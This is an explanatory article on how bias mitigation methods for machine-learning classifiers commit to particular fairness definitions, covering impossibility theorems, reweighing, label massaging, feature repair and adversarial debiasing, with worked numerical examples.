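# How bias mitigation algorithms commit to a definition of fairness, and why the commitment is rarely documented

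## Bias mitigation and the definitions of fairness it can pursue

In machine learning, bias mitigation is the practice of altering a system so that it treats demographic groups or individuals more fairly. Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. A developer trains a classifier on past cases. Each case consists of features, such as income or length of employment, and a label, the true answer the classifier should learn to predict. Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cases more likely to have a positive label, and then apply a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. Researchers call the scores soft outputs and the yes-or-no decisions hard outputs.

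Data about past cases often reflect discrimination, and a classifier that learns from them can repeat it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, used to judge whether treatment is unfair. Deleting that attribute from the data seldom solves the problem, because other features usually reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features "redundant encodings". Researchers have therefore built algorithms to reduce bias more actively. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) defines a bias mitigation method as any algorithmic intervention meant to reduce bias, and reports that hundreds have been proposed in the past 15 years. According to the paper, the design choices inside a method lead it to enforce a particular notion of fairness.

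A bias mitigation method can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some cases more weight or altering labels. In-processing changes the training procedure, often by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing leaves the trained model as it is and adjusts its outputs, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some using more than one. The stage often depends on circumstances. For example, a bank that buys its credit scores from an outside firm cannot retrain the model, so it can only adjust the scores it receives.

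A method needs a fairness notion, which is a definition of what makes a system fair, usually stated as a mathematical condition. The stage does not determine this definition.

### The main definitions

G is a person's group, Y is the true label (1 if positive), Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 if it accepts the person) and S is the score. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people who meet condition B.

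Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The true label does not appear in this condition. Anyone who knows the decisions and the groups can check it.

Equal opportunity requires that people whose true label is positive be accepted at the same rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

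This rate is the true positive rate. Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people whose true label is negative, so that the false positive rate is equal as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues proposed both of these definitions as replacements for demographic parity.

Calibration runs in the other direction, from the score to the label. A given score must correspond to the same probability of a positive label in each group:

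P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version also requires that this probability equal s, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires the share of accepted people who are truly positive to be the same in each group. Equalized odds addresses the complaint of an applicant who would have repaid but was refused a loan that similar people in the other group received. Calibration addresses the concern of a lender who wants a given score to imply the same chance of repayment in each group. If it doesn't, the lender has a reason to consider the applicant's group as well.

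Two other definitions concern individuals rather than group averages. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar decisions, given some agreed measure of similarity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

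### Two groups of 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a benefit. In group A, 60 are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. Being qualified is the positive true label, so the base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive) are 60% and 30%.

A perfect classifier accepts all 90 qualified people and nobody else. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which violates demographic parity.

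If the number of places stays at 90 but 45 people are selected from each group, qualified people first, demographic parity holds exactly. In group A, 15 qualified people lose their places. In group B, all 30 qualified people and 15 unqualified people get in. The true positive rate is now 75% in group A and 100% in group B, and the false positive rates are zero and about 21%, respectively.

Hardt and colleagues regard this kind of outcome as a serious flaw, because demographic parity rules out even the perfect classifier. They add that it would let an employer choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Their objection is strong where the label records a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid, but weaker where it records somebody's earlier judgement. If "qualified" means "a past manager rated this person highly", and past managers underrated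 group B, then the 60 and the 30 are themselves products of discrimination, and a classifier that predicts them perfectly reproduces that discrimination. The choice between the two notions therefore depends largely on how far one trusts the label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that true labels are also often scarce, which is one reason why legal frameworks rely on demographic parity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, calls for an equivalent test when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation.

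### Why no method can satisfy them all

Could a cleverer method have satisfied both notions in the example? Bargh and colleagues give a short proof that it could not, short of giving up on prediction. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups share one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR). The selection rate in group A is then 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR, and in group B it is 0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR. Subtracting one from the other leaves

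0.3 × (TPR − FPR)

where 0.3 is the gap in base rates. Demographic parity needs this to be zero. Either the base rates are equal, or the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which a coin toss would do just as well. Tossing a coin for each applicant would accept, on average, 30 qualified and 20 unqualified people in group A, and 15 qualified and 35 unqualified people in group B. Both notions hold and the classifier is useless.

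The better-known results set equalized odds against calibration, and they came out of a public dispute. COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, using an identity that holds within any group:

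FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people accepted (or, with COMPAS, labelled high-risk) who are truly positive. The identity follows from writing the number of false positives in terms of the number of true positives. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their FPRs must also differ, unless there are no false positives.

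Suppose an imperfect classifier, applied to the 200 applicants, accepts 48 of the 60 qualified people in group A and 24 of the 30 in group B. It also accepts 12 of the 40 unqualified people in A and 6 of the 70 in B. In both groups, 80% of those accepted are qualified, so predictive parity holds, and 80% of the qualified are accepted, so equal opportunity holds too. But the false positive rate is 30% in A and about 9% in B. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, covering 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, an imperfect tool with predictive parity had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

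Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They asked for calibration in the strict sense, and for the average score of truly positive people to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of truly negative people. All three conditions can hold together in only two cases: the data allow perfect prediction, or the base rates are equal. The reasoning fits in a few lines. Strict calibration forces the average score in each group to equal its base rate, 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people, in both groups alike. Then

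0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

Subtracting gives x − y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, establish when a score can satisfy two fairness definitions at once if base rates are unequal. A score can satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds (both extended from decisions to scores) only if it is unrelated to the label. It can satisfy equalized odds and calibration only if it predicts perfectly. No score can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration. They also prove that, even when base rates are equal, a model can pass any finite list of such tests while the groups' data still differ in a way that some further test would detect.

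The impossibility theorems matter to some extent in practice, where nobody insists on exact equality, but how much depends on the data. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting notions of fairness at once, and concludes that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that nearly satisfying their three conditions requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The two findings can be reconciled because the size of the conflict varies with the base rates. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. By the subtraction above, base rates of 60% and 30% produce a 21-point gap in selection rates, while the Florida base rates would produce a gap of about 8 points. Someone who tolerates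 a 10-point gap would see a conflict in the first case but not the second. The answer therefore also depends on the tolerance, which somebody has to set.

Another way around the theorems is to impose different definitions of fairness at different steps. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar in which a calibrated score feeds a classifier with equal error rates. This is possible because the score and the decision are different outputs. But Chouldechova's identity implies that the decisions will still lack predictive parity.

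Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, offers a more radical reply, arguing that the impossibility comes from studying one decision in isolation. Better schooling might raise group B's base rate to 60%, and milder consequences for the people turned down would make the errors matter less. Green is right that the theorems do not limit such reforms, but they do limit bias mitigation methods, which take the groups and their base rates as given. Developers who leave the model alone do not avoid the choice either, because ordinary training tends to produce calibrated predictions, as Green also observes. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, every classifier fails to satisfy at least one of these notions of fairness, whether or not anyone chose which.

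### Aim, metric and result

A bias mitigation method designed for demographic parity may produce a system whose outputs satisfy a different notion of fairness, or none. Designing for a notion is easily confused with satisfying it. A fairness metric is a number that measures how far a system departs from a particular notion, and the evaluator who picks the metric may have a different notion in mind from the designer's.

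Suppose a developer adds a penalty for unequal selection rates but makes it too weak to close the gap. The classifier then accepts 55 people from group A and 35 from group B, choosing qualified people first. The table compares this case with the earlier ones, with group A's figure before group B's.

| Classifier | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
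| Perfect | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 45 from each group | 45 / 45 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 21% | 100% / 67% |
| Coin toss (on average) | 50 / 50 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 60% / 30% |
| Imperfect, with predictive parity | 60 / 30 | 80% / 80% | 30% / 9% | 80% / 80% |
| Weak penalty | 55 / 35 | 92% / 100% | 0% / 7% | 100% / 86% |

The developer with the weak penalty aimed at demographic parity, but the result satisfies none of the notions in the table. Compared with the perfect classifier, it narrows the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 20 but widens the gap in true positive rates from zero to 8 points. An evaluator will therefore report that the intervention made things better or worse depending on which gap they measure.

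Evaluators who agree on a definition of fairness can still disagree about how to measure it. Selection rates of 10% and 5% differ by only five percentage points, but a test modelled on the "80% rule" in discrimination law, which compares rates as a ratio, would count this as a clear failure because one rate is half the other. The result also depends on whether evaluators look at scores or decisions. Chouldechova notes that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. Finally, it depends on how they define the groups, since equal rates for men and women and equal rates across races do not ensure equal rates for every combination of sex and race.

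Defrance and colleagues sort methods by the fairness guarantee each offers. Some guarantee that a condition will hold to within a set tolerance, some offer only a way to adjust the strength of the intervention, and some offer neither. Guarantees also depend on assumptions. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a classifier against a second model, the adversary, which predicts the protected attribute from the classifier's output. Depending on what other information the adversary receives, the method can aim at demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. Their proof that the chosen notion will hold assumes that training converges and that the classifier's output ends up giving the adversary no help in predicting the protected attribute. They acknowledge that most uses of neural networks do not meet the proof's mathematical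 assumptions, but on census data they came within about one percentage point of equalized odds.

Mitigation methods have done less well in other tests. *Reranking individuals* (2024) compared them on five datasets and found that in the large majority of cases they failed to satisfy a fairness metric. Only post-processing methods tended to satisfy the metric they were optimising, and some interventions widened the gap between groups.

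## Methods that change the training data

Pre-processing relies on the idea that a classifier trained on data without discrimination is likely to discriminate less, as Kamiran and Calders explain in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). This is not guaranteed, because a fairness notion can hold in the training data and still fail in the classifier's decisions.

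### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the gap between two groups' rates of positive labels or positive predictions. A gap of zero is demographic parity. Reweighing closes the gap in the data without editing any record. It gives each training case a weight, so that a case with a weight of 2 counts as much as two ordinary cases. For a case from group s with label y, the weight is

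w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

Each case's weight is the share of cases that would have its combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually have it. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence therefore count for more.

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 60 of 100 are qualified in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. Half of all applicants belong to A and 45% are qualified, so if group and qualification were independent, 22.5% of all applicants would be qualified members of A. The actual figure is 30%, so qualified members of A each get a weight of 22.5/30, or 0.75.

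| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| A, unqualified | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| B, qualified | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| B, unqualified | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 45%, so label and group are independent, which is demographic parity in the data. The overall share of positive labels also stays at 45%. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep that share unchanged because they had in mind decisions with limited places, such as university admissions.

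Reweighing the training data does not guarantee anything about the model's decisions. Training minimises the total weighted error. If the features predict the label perfectly, a flexible classifier can get every case right, and its error is then zero whatever the weights. It accepts the same 60 people from A and 30 from B as it would have without reweighing.

The weights matter only where the features leave some doubt about whether an applicant is qualified. If a share p of the applicants in one group who look identical to the classifier are qualified, the classifier minimises weighted error by accepting them when p times the weight for qualified people exceeds (1 − p) times the weight for unqualified people. The weights move the cut-off from 50% in both groups to about 65% in group A and about 34% in group B, provided that the features reveal group membership. Reweighing therefore acts much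 like setting a separate threshold for each group, but nobody has chosen those thresholds to equalise selection rates. How far the rates converge depends on how many people fall between the old and new cut-offs.

The CDEI, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, found that reweighing roughly halved the gap in selection rates on census data, but questioned whether the method aims at demographic parity. Giving extra weight to qualified members of the disadvantaged group should reduce false negatives in that group, which could bring a model closer to equalized odds, and the method might also improve calibration. The formula does aim at demographic parity in the training data, but in the trained model the side effects may be larger than the intended one. The documentation of AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, describes reweighing only as a way "to ensure fairness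 before classification".

### Changing labels

Kamiran and Calders also proposed "massaging", which changes some of the labels. It first trains a model on the original data to score everyone. It then relabels the highest-scoring negative cases in the disadvantaged group as positive, and the same number of the lowest-scoring positive cases in the favoured group as negative. The number of changes needed on each side is

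M = gap × (size of A × size of B) / total

For the 200 applicants this is 0.3 × 10,000 / 200 = 15. The method relabels fifteen unqualified people in B as qualified and fifteen qualified people in A as unqualified, so each group ends up with 45 positive labels. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would reproduce the earlier case of 45 places for each group, with its unequal true positive rates.

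Massaging involves guessing which people were misjudged. Kamiran and Calders relabel borderline cases because doing so reduces accuracy the least, but that is not evidence that past decision-makers erred on those cases in particular. The scores that identify the borderline cases also come from a model trained on the biased labels.

Their own illustration shows how much depends on which groups the developer compares. Of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women have positive labels, meaning they were accepted. The method changes the label of a woman with a score of 40% to positive and that of a man with a score of 69% to negative, so that three men and three women have positive labels. But the woman is a native of the country and the man is not, so the number of native applicants with positive labels rises from five of six to all six, while the number of non-native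 applicants with positive labels falls from one of four to none.

Relabelling can also be used to pursue individual fairness. Hort and colleagues describe a method by Luong and colleagues that relabels people to match their nearest neighbours in the data, so that similar individuals have similar labels.

Label changing has one advantage over the other pre-processing methods. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, proved that predictions can discriminate even after a developer has removed all discrimination from the training data, and that only methods that change nothing but the label can guarantee against this. A classifier's selection rate in a group equals the rate of positive labels, plus the share of people it wrongly accepts, minus the share it wrongly rejects. If the labels have no gap between groups, any gap in the predictions must come from unequal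 errors, which a developer can measure and limit. But if the developer changed the features for training, the errors measured on the changed data may not carry over to new people, whose features are unaltered.

Zhang, Wu and Wu defined discrimination causally, as the effect of the protected attribute on the label. They counted every such effect as discriminatory, including any that runs through education or experience, because the total effect is the easiest to interpret and estimate. Under their assumptions, the total effect equals the difference in selection rates, so this simplification turned their causal definition into demographic parity.

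### Changing features

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the disparate impact remover, which changes the features but not the labels. The method is meant to prevent violations of the 80% rule, a looser version of demographic parity under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's.

The method rests on a link between unequal selection and the ability to guess someone's group. Suppose a classifier accepts a share β of the disadvantaged group and β/0.8 of the favoured group, exactly at the limit of the rule. An observer could guess that everyone accepted belongs to the favoured group and everyone rejected to the other. The guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and 1 − β/0.8 of the favoured group. The average of these two error rates is

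1/2 − β/8

A classifier that breaks the rule makes group membership even easier to guess. So if nobody can guess it from the features with an average error this low, no classifier that uses only those features can break the rule at that selection rate. With β at 30%, the limit is about 46%. In the two-group example, the perfect classifier accepts 60% of A and 30% of B, and guessing from its decisions gives an average error of only 35%. For very selective decisions, β is close to zero and the limit is close to 50%, so even a faint clue to group membership can bring the error below the limit.

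To remove the clues, the method ranks people within their own group on each feature and gives people of equal rank the same new value, the median of the groups' values at that rank. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank, so both receive 625. The repaired scores have the same distribution in both groups, so they carry no information about sex. Texas similarly ranks students within groups when it admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas.

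The proof covers a single feature. When there are several, the method repairs each one separately, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half of each group has high savings. In group A, the people with high incomes also have high savings, while in group B they have low savings. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. But a classifier that accepts people whose income and savings are both high or both low selects everyone in A and nobody in B.

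Features without a natural order, such as marital status, cannot be ranked, and Feldman and colleagues dropped them in their experiments. When the CDEI tried the method on census data, the gap in selection rates barely changed. The CDEI suggested that features closely tied to sex, including marital status, were the reason. The guarantee also holds only if the user repairs the features of every new applicant, which requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision.

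Users can choose a partial repair by setting λ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far each value moves towards the full repair. At λ = 0.5, each value moves halfway, so the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. Because λ does not set the remaining gap in selection rates, a λ of 0.8 is unrelated to the 80% rule.

The correlation remover in Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit that began at Microsoft, is simpler. It fits a linear regression that predicts each feature from the protected attribute and keeps only the part of the feature that the regression does not explain. With two groups, this shifts each group's values so that the averages match. In the test-score example, women's scores fall by 75 points and men's rise by 75, so both groups average 475.

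A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so groups with equal feature averages have equal average scores. This satisfies demographic parity for average scores, but not necessarily for decisions. The women's scores still have twice the spread of the men's. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 475 selects half of each group, but a threshold of 575 selects about 16% of women and 2% of men, even though the correlation between sex and score is zero. Nonlinear models can also use the difference in spread to tell the groups apart.

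Learned fair representations, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, replace the features altogether. The method sorts people into clusters so that the probability of belonging to any given cluster is the same for both groups, and a classifier then sees only the clusters. A group's selection rate is the sum, over all clusters, of

P(cluster | group) × P(accepted | cluster)

The first factor is equal across groups by design, and the second is equal because the classifier treats everyone in a cluster alike. Demographic parity therefore holds as long as the clusters really are balanced.

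As well as balancing the groups, the method tries to preserve information about each person. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, interpret it as an attempt to combine individual fairness with demographic parity. These aims conflict when the groups' features differ, because balanced clusters must then put dissimilar people together. The developer's weighting of the aims determines which notion of fairness prevails, and the results can be erratic. In the CDEI's tests, the gap in selection rates by race almost disappeared, while the gap by sex nearly doubled.

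### What each method assumes about the world

Friedler and colleagues distinguish the construct, which is what a decision-maker wants to know, from the observation, which is what the data record. A university may care about perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. They contrast two worldviews about how the two are related. "What you see is what you get" holds that observations represent the construct accurately. "We're all equal" holds that groups are alike in the construct, so that any difference between them in the data comes from biased measurement.

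Equal selection rates can correct an injustice or create one, depending on which worldview is true. Friedler and colleagues prove that methods which equalise outcomes between groups prevent discrimination if the groups really are equal. If the observed data are accurate, however, the same methods treat similar people differently. Friedler and colleagues classify pre-processing methods, including those of Kamiran and Calders, Feldman and colleagues, and Zemel and colleagues, as attempts to reconstruct the unbiased world on the assumption that we're all equal.

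The methods differ, however, in what they assume is distorted. Reweighing and massaging treat the gap in labels between groups as the error. The disparate impact remover assumes that people's ranks within their group are reliable but comparisons between groups are not, though it leaves the original labels unchanged for training. The correlation remover is suitable if biased measurement has shifted the values for everyone in a group by the same amount.

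Reality may match neither worldview. Suppose 60% of group A and 45% of group B are truly qualified, but biased records put B's figure at 30%. Selecting 60% of A and 30% of B is unfair to B, while selecting both groups at the same rate is unfair to A. Data alone cannot show how large the true difference is. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending, which is recorded through arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high, but nobody can measure the true rate.

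A developer can also choose equal selection rates without believing that the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the differences are real but lie outside people's control and should not count. Kamiran and Calders rely on both readings. One of their examples is an employment bureau whose records reflect a preference for white men, so the labels are wrong. Another is a bank that uses ethnicity as a stand-in for whether a borrower's family could help with repayments. There the labels may be accurate, and the objection is that the bank should not judge applicants by their ethnicity. The mathematics is the same for both readings, so someone who sees only the weights cannot tell which reason the developer had.

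Friedler and colleagues tie group notions of fairness to the worldview "we're all equal" and individual fairness to "what you see is what you get". *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) disputes this pairing. Calibration is a group notion, but it allows for recorded differences in base rates and so fits "what you see is what you get". An individual notion can fit "we're all equal" if its measure of similarity accounts for the extra obstacles that one group faced. The objection is sound, but it changes little about how to read the methods above, because nearly all aim at demographic parity.

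### Experiments with different kinds of bias

Researchers know the true labels in simulated data, unlike in real records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes experiments, first published with four co-authors in 2023, on simulated data with two kinds of bias. Historical bias means that unequal treatment has produced real differences between groups, which the data record accurately. Measurement bias means that the data misrepresent the groups. The experiments compared an unmodified classifier with "blinding", which removes the protected attribute from the data, and with group-specific thresholds that enforce a chosen notion of fairness. They did not test reweighing or feature repair, but the results still bear on when demographic parity is an appropriate goal, because it was one of the notions enforced.

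The first setting was college admissions based on test scores. Under historical bias, the scores correctly reflected skills that differed between groups. The unmodified classifier violated every group notion tested, and the violations grew with the bias. Blinding the classifier to group membership had no effect, because the scores already carried the group difference. Enforcing demographic parity equalized acceptance rates, but it reduced accuracy and widened the gaps between groups in true positive rates and in the share of accepted people who were truly positive.

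Under measurement bias, both groups were equally skilled, but the test understated one group's skills. The unmodified classifier used the protected attribute to correct for this, losing a little accuracy and treating neither group unfairly. Blinding removed that correction and made the classifier unfair by every metric. Feature repair would adjust the scores in advance, and its assumption that the groups are equal would be true here. But a developer looking at the recorded data could hardly tell the two situations apart, because one group scores lower in both.

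In the second setting, lending, the bias was in the labels. Under historical bias, women really did repay less often because of structural disadvantage. The simulated features contained no information about sex, so blinding the classifier to sex was enough to equalise selection rates. Under measurement bias, men and women were equally creditworthy, but bank clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines, so the records showed men repaying more often. Baumann trained the classifiers on these records and evaluated them against the true labels.

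Accuracy fell as the records became more biased, and methods that equalise error rates failed because they measured errors against incorrect labels. A developer who enforced equal opportunity on the records would have judged the model fair and accurate when it was neither. Only blinding and demographic parity, which ignore the recorded label when comparing groups, removed the unfairness completely. Demographic parity's success depended on the simulated bias lowering every woman's underlying repayment score by the same amount. Baumann notes that group-specific thresholds would be less effective if the mislabelling also depended on other characteristics.

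## Methods that change how the model is trained

Training adjusts a classifier's weights, the numbers that turn features into a score, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. In-processing builds a measure of unfairness into this procedure. The components of that measure, such as the scores, the true labels and the people it compares, determine which definition of fairness the method implements.

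### Adversarial debiasing

In the adversarial debiasing of Zhang and colleagues, training pushes the classifier towards accurate predictions that give the second model, the adversary, little help in guessing the protected attribute. The developer selects a notion by deciding what the adversary receives:

- For demographic parity, it receives only the classifier's output.
- For equalized odds, it receives the output and the true label.
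- For equal opportunity, it trains only on people whose true label is positive.

Giving the adversary the true label matters because the label is often correlated with group membership. In the example of 200 applicants, two thirds of the qualified people belong to group A. An adversary that receives only the output can therefore learn about the group from any accurate prediction, and the classifier has to give up accuracy to prevent this. If the adversary also has the label, an accurate prediction adds no information, so the output helps it only if the classifier's errors differ between the groups.

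At each step, the adversary changes its own weights to reduce its loss, L_A. The classifier, whose prediction loss is L_P, moves its weights in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

The gradient ∇ of a loss measures how fast the loss rises as each of the classifier's weights increases, so moving the weights against it reduces the loss. The middle term is the projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A, the part of the first gradient that lies along the second. The last term raises the adversary's loss, with a strength α that the developer sets.

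Suppose the classifier has two weights, ∇L_P is (2, 1), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 0.25. The projection is (2, 0), so the expression equals (−0.25, 1). The first weight rises slightly, which raises the adversary's loss, and the second falls, which lowers the prediction loss without affecting the adversary. Without the projection, the expression would be (1.75, 1), and the first weight would fall, lowering both the prediction loss and the adversary's loss.

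Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about the result. Proposition 1 concerns the point at which both models stop changing. The adversary cannot lower its loss, L_A, by changing its own weights, so it does at least as well as if it ignored the classifier's output. The classifier cannot raise L_A by changing its own weights, so the adversary does no better than it would against a classifier that gave everyone the same output. The classifier's output therefore gives the adversary no advantage. The proof assumes that L_A is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the classifier's, which is rarely true of neural networks.

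Propositions 2 and 3 use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to translate "no advantage" into a fairness notion. H(G) is the uncertainty about a person's group, which is 1 bit for two groups of equal size. H(G | Ŷ) is the uncertainty that remains once the classifier's output is known, and it is the lowest loss an adversary can reach with only that output. If the output and the group are related in any way, H(G | Ŷ) is smaller than H(G). So if an optimal adversary's loss is still H(G), the output and the group are unrelated, which is demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also has the true label, and the condition becomes H(G | Ŷ, Y) = H(G | Y).

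The table applies both tests to two of the earlier classifiers, with losses in bits.

| Classifier | Lowest loss, output only | Needed for demographic parity | Lowest loss, output and label | Needed for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 45 from each group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Each classifier passes one test and fails the other. An adversary given only the output would push training away from the perfect classifier, but an adversary also given the label would not.

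The two propositions assume that training reaches this state and that the adversary is as good as its inputs allow. A weaker adversary enforces a weaker notion of fairness. For instance, if it can detect only linear relationships, training ensures only that no linear relationship remains.

The adversary receives scores because a yes-or-no decision has no gradient. If scores are unrelated to group, selection rates are equal across groups at every threshold, which is stricter than parity at the threshold in use. In their test on census data, Zhang and colleagues added an adjustable factor that could push the scores close to yes-or-no decisions.

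The model in that test predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the goal was equalized odds between men and women. The first attempts often ended up closer to demographic parity, even though the adversary had the right inputs. Increasing α during training corrected this. The false positive rates went from 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men to 6.5% and 7.0%. The false negative rates went from 44.9% for women and 36.7% for men to 44.6% and 43.5%.

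Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, but the gap closed largely because the classifier made more mistakes. It identified 327 of the 590 high-earning women, up from 325, and 1,840 of the 3,256 high-earning men, down from 2,062. It also wrongly labelled 313 women as high earners, up from 120. It still predicted that about 12% of women and 22% of men were high earners, a difference that equalized odds allows.

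### Adversarially fair representations

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) move the adversary earlier in the model. Their method, LAFTR, converts each person's features into a new set of numbers, called a representation, and the adversary predicts the person's group from it. LAFTR is meant to let a data owner pass the representation to other firms, whose classifiers would then be fair even if those firms made no effort to ensure it.

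For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the share of group A it identifies correctly, plus the same share for group B, minus 1. Anyone can turn a classifier into such an adversary by guessing that accepted people belong to A and rejected people to B. For the perfect classifier in the earlier example, this gives 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3, which equals its gap in selection rates. The best possible adversary must score at least as high, so its score is an upper limit on the gap of any classifier that uses the representation. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the score adds up the shares it identifies correctly in all four combinations of group and label.

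Madras and colleagues trained models on the same census data with three versions of the score, one each for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. They measured every model against all three notions. When they required a small gap on a given notion, the model trained for that notion was the most accurate. The pattern was less consistent when they allowed larger gaps, which they attribute to unstable training. They conclude that the choice of the adversary's objective "is crucial to fair prediction".

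The name of a fairness definition may not be enough to identify the training objective. Madras and colleagues define equal opportunity using people whose true label is negative, so in their experiments it means equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues use the same term to mean equal true positive rates.

The way the adversary's errors are averaged also affects whether it detects a difference between groups. Madras and colleagues give an example in which 95% of people belong to a majority group and the representation is a single digit, 0 or 1. The digit is 1 for about 3% of the majority and 40% of the minority. Most people with a 1 still belong to the majority, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss averaged over everyone, predicts "majority" every time and misses the difference. An adversary trained on the group-by-group score would predict according to the digit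 and detect the gap of 37 percentage points.

The entropy argument still holds in this example, because it relies on the adversary's estimated probabilities, which do change with the digit. But knowing the digit lowers the adversary's loss by only about 0.05 bits, whereas the same gap would lower it by about 0.17 bits if the groups were equally large. Training that balances accuracy against this loss will therefore do less to close a gap that affects a small minority.

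### Penalties and constraints

Madras and colleagues point out that using an optimal adversary with access only to the predictions, groups and labels is equivalent to adding the gap to the loss. Many methods control unfairness directly, without an adversary, by using a penalty or a constraint. Penalty methods add λ times a measure of unfairness to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength, while constrained methods minimise the loss subject to a limit on the measure.

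Kamishima and colleagues introduced one of the earliest penalties, the prejudice remover, in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012). It penalises the mutual information between prediction and group, H(G) − H(G | Ŷ), which is also the information available to an adversary that sees only the output. The penalty is zero only under demographic parity. Because it does not include the true label, no value of λ makes the method optimise for equalized odds. The perfect classifier in the earlier example incurs a penalty of about 0.07 bits.

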